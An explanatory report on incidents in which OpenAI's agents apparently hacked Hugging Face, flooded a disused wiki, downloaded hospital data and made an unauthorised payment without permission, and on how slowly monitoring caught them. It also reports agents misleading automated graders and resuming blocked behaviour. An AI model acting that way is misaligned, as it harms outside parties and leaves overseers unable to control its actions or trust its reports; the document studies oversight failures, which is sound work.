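The Hugging Face attack is an exception, because OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised an alert two weeks earlier. Staff saw the alert but misjudged it. According to California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, OpenAI took the activity for part of the test. The mistake is understandable, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so an agent doing something forbidden looks much like one doing its job. Hugging Face's staff had no reason to expect hacking, so to them the same behaviour was a flagrant error.

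Outsiders noticed the Hugging Face case first, and they were also the first to tell the public about another. In September, outside researchers reported some 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused wiki for German software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's staff found most of the other known cases, but often only after the attack prompted them to search old records.

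Those records were often easy to understand. Forlini describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical. An automated grader marked some of its answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the behaviour. A person could have seen the problem without unusual skill, but only by reading the record. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation of this kind. This monitoring depends on readable reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, harder to monitor.

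When OpenAI ordered halts, they mostly took effect. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible for the attack. On 29 July they found one more version still running and stopped it. OpenAI does not describe this version as resisting, and the company had apparently lost track of it. The messages in early July are more worrying, because the agents resumed behaviour that OpenAI had tried to prevent.

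OpenAI found that some agents had tried to mislead the automated graders but found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. It is now building a tool to stop tests quickly across the company. None of the cases shows what would happen if a capable agent had a strong reason to resist shutdown.

### What the known cases leave out

The table can include only incidents that someone has discovered and made public. According to Infobae, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had disclosed only 27 of these cases. If so, the public record held about a third of the incidents the company knew of. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the suit singles it out for a problem at every major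 AI laboratory.

Companies may also have no duty to report such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that European reporting deadlines cover serious security breaches and serious harm. Thousands of posts on a disused wiki don't clearly count as either.

There is little independent evidence on the links that matter most. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed the attack, but that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alert that staff dismissed in June and the days when OpenAI discovered its own role. In November OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations access to some of its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, is allowed to study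 only models and training periods agreed in advance, according to Inc. Russia.

OpenAI appears to have noticed its September and October incidents within days, but its June incidents only after months. Better monitoring may explain the difference, but recent incidents would look quickly caught even without it, because those that take months to discover are not yet listed. An October incident that takes four months to discover will not appear in any list until February.

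These agents are also a weak test of what happens when overseers can't follow a system's work. OpenAI's staff could understand an unauthorised payment as soon as they looked at it. Most of the known failures came from the volume of activity, records nobody had read, or an alert that staff misread. The fruit fly analysis is closer to the difficulty a superhuman AI would pose, because the result looked right. Even there, though, the scientists knew the correct method.

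### Mistaking a quick halt for good detection

When a company halts its AI within hours of recognising a problem, this shows only that the last steps of its oversight worked. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, the day it understood what had happened, but that was nine days after the main attack began and 23 days after the alert that staff had dismissed. The unauthorised payment of 26 June was also in its records that day, and nobody found it until September.

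Suppose a company has 100 incidents, discovers 30 of them and stops each within a day of discovering it. Its records will show 30 successes out of 30, although it discovered only 30 percent of the incidents. If it discovered some of the 30 only after the harm was done, it caught less than 30 percent in time.

A broad pause may be a response to poor detection. A company that could tell which of its training runs were dangerous would need to stop only those. OpenAI's September pause covered its most advanced models in general, which is reasonable for overseers who know they are missing problems. But a pause helps less if it is short, and California's complaint alleges that this one lasted only five days.

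An account that gives the date of a halt but not the date of the act doesn't show how quickly anyone detected the problem. Readers can ask when the agent acted, when someone first saw a sign of it, and when that person understood the sign. In the September escape, the pause came at most five days after the act. OpenAI acted on the shelved model before the public could use it. These facts are better evidence of detection than the speed of any shutdown, but they don't show how many other problems the same monitoring missed.
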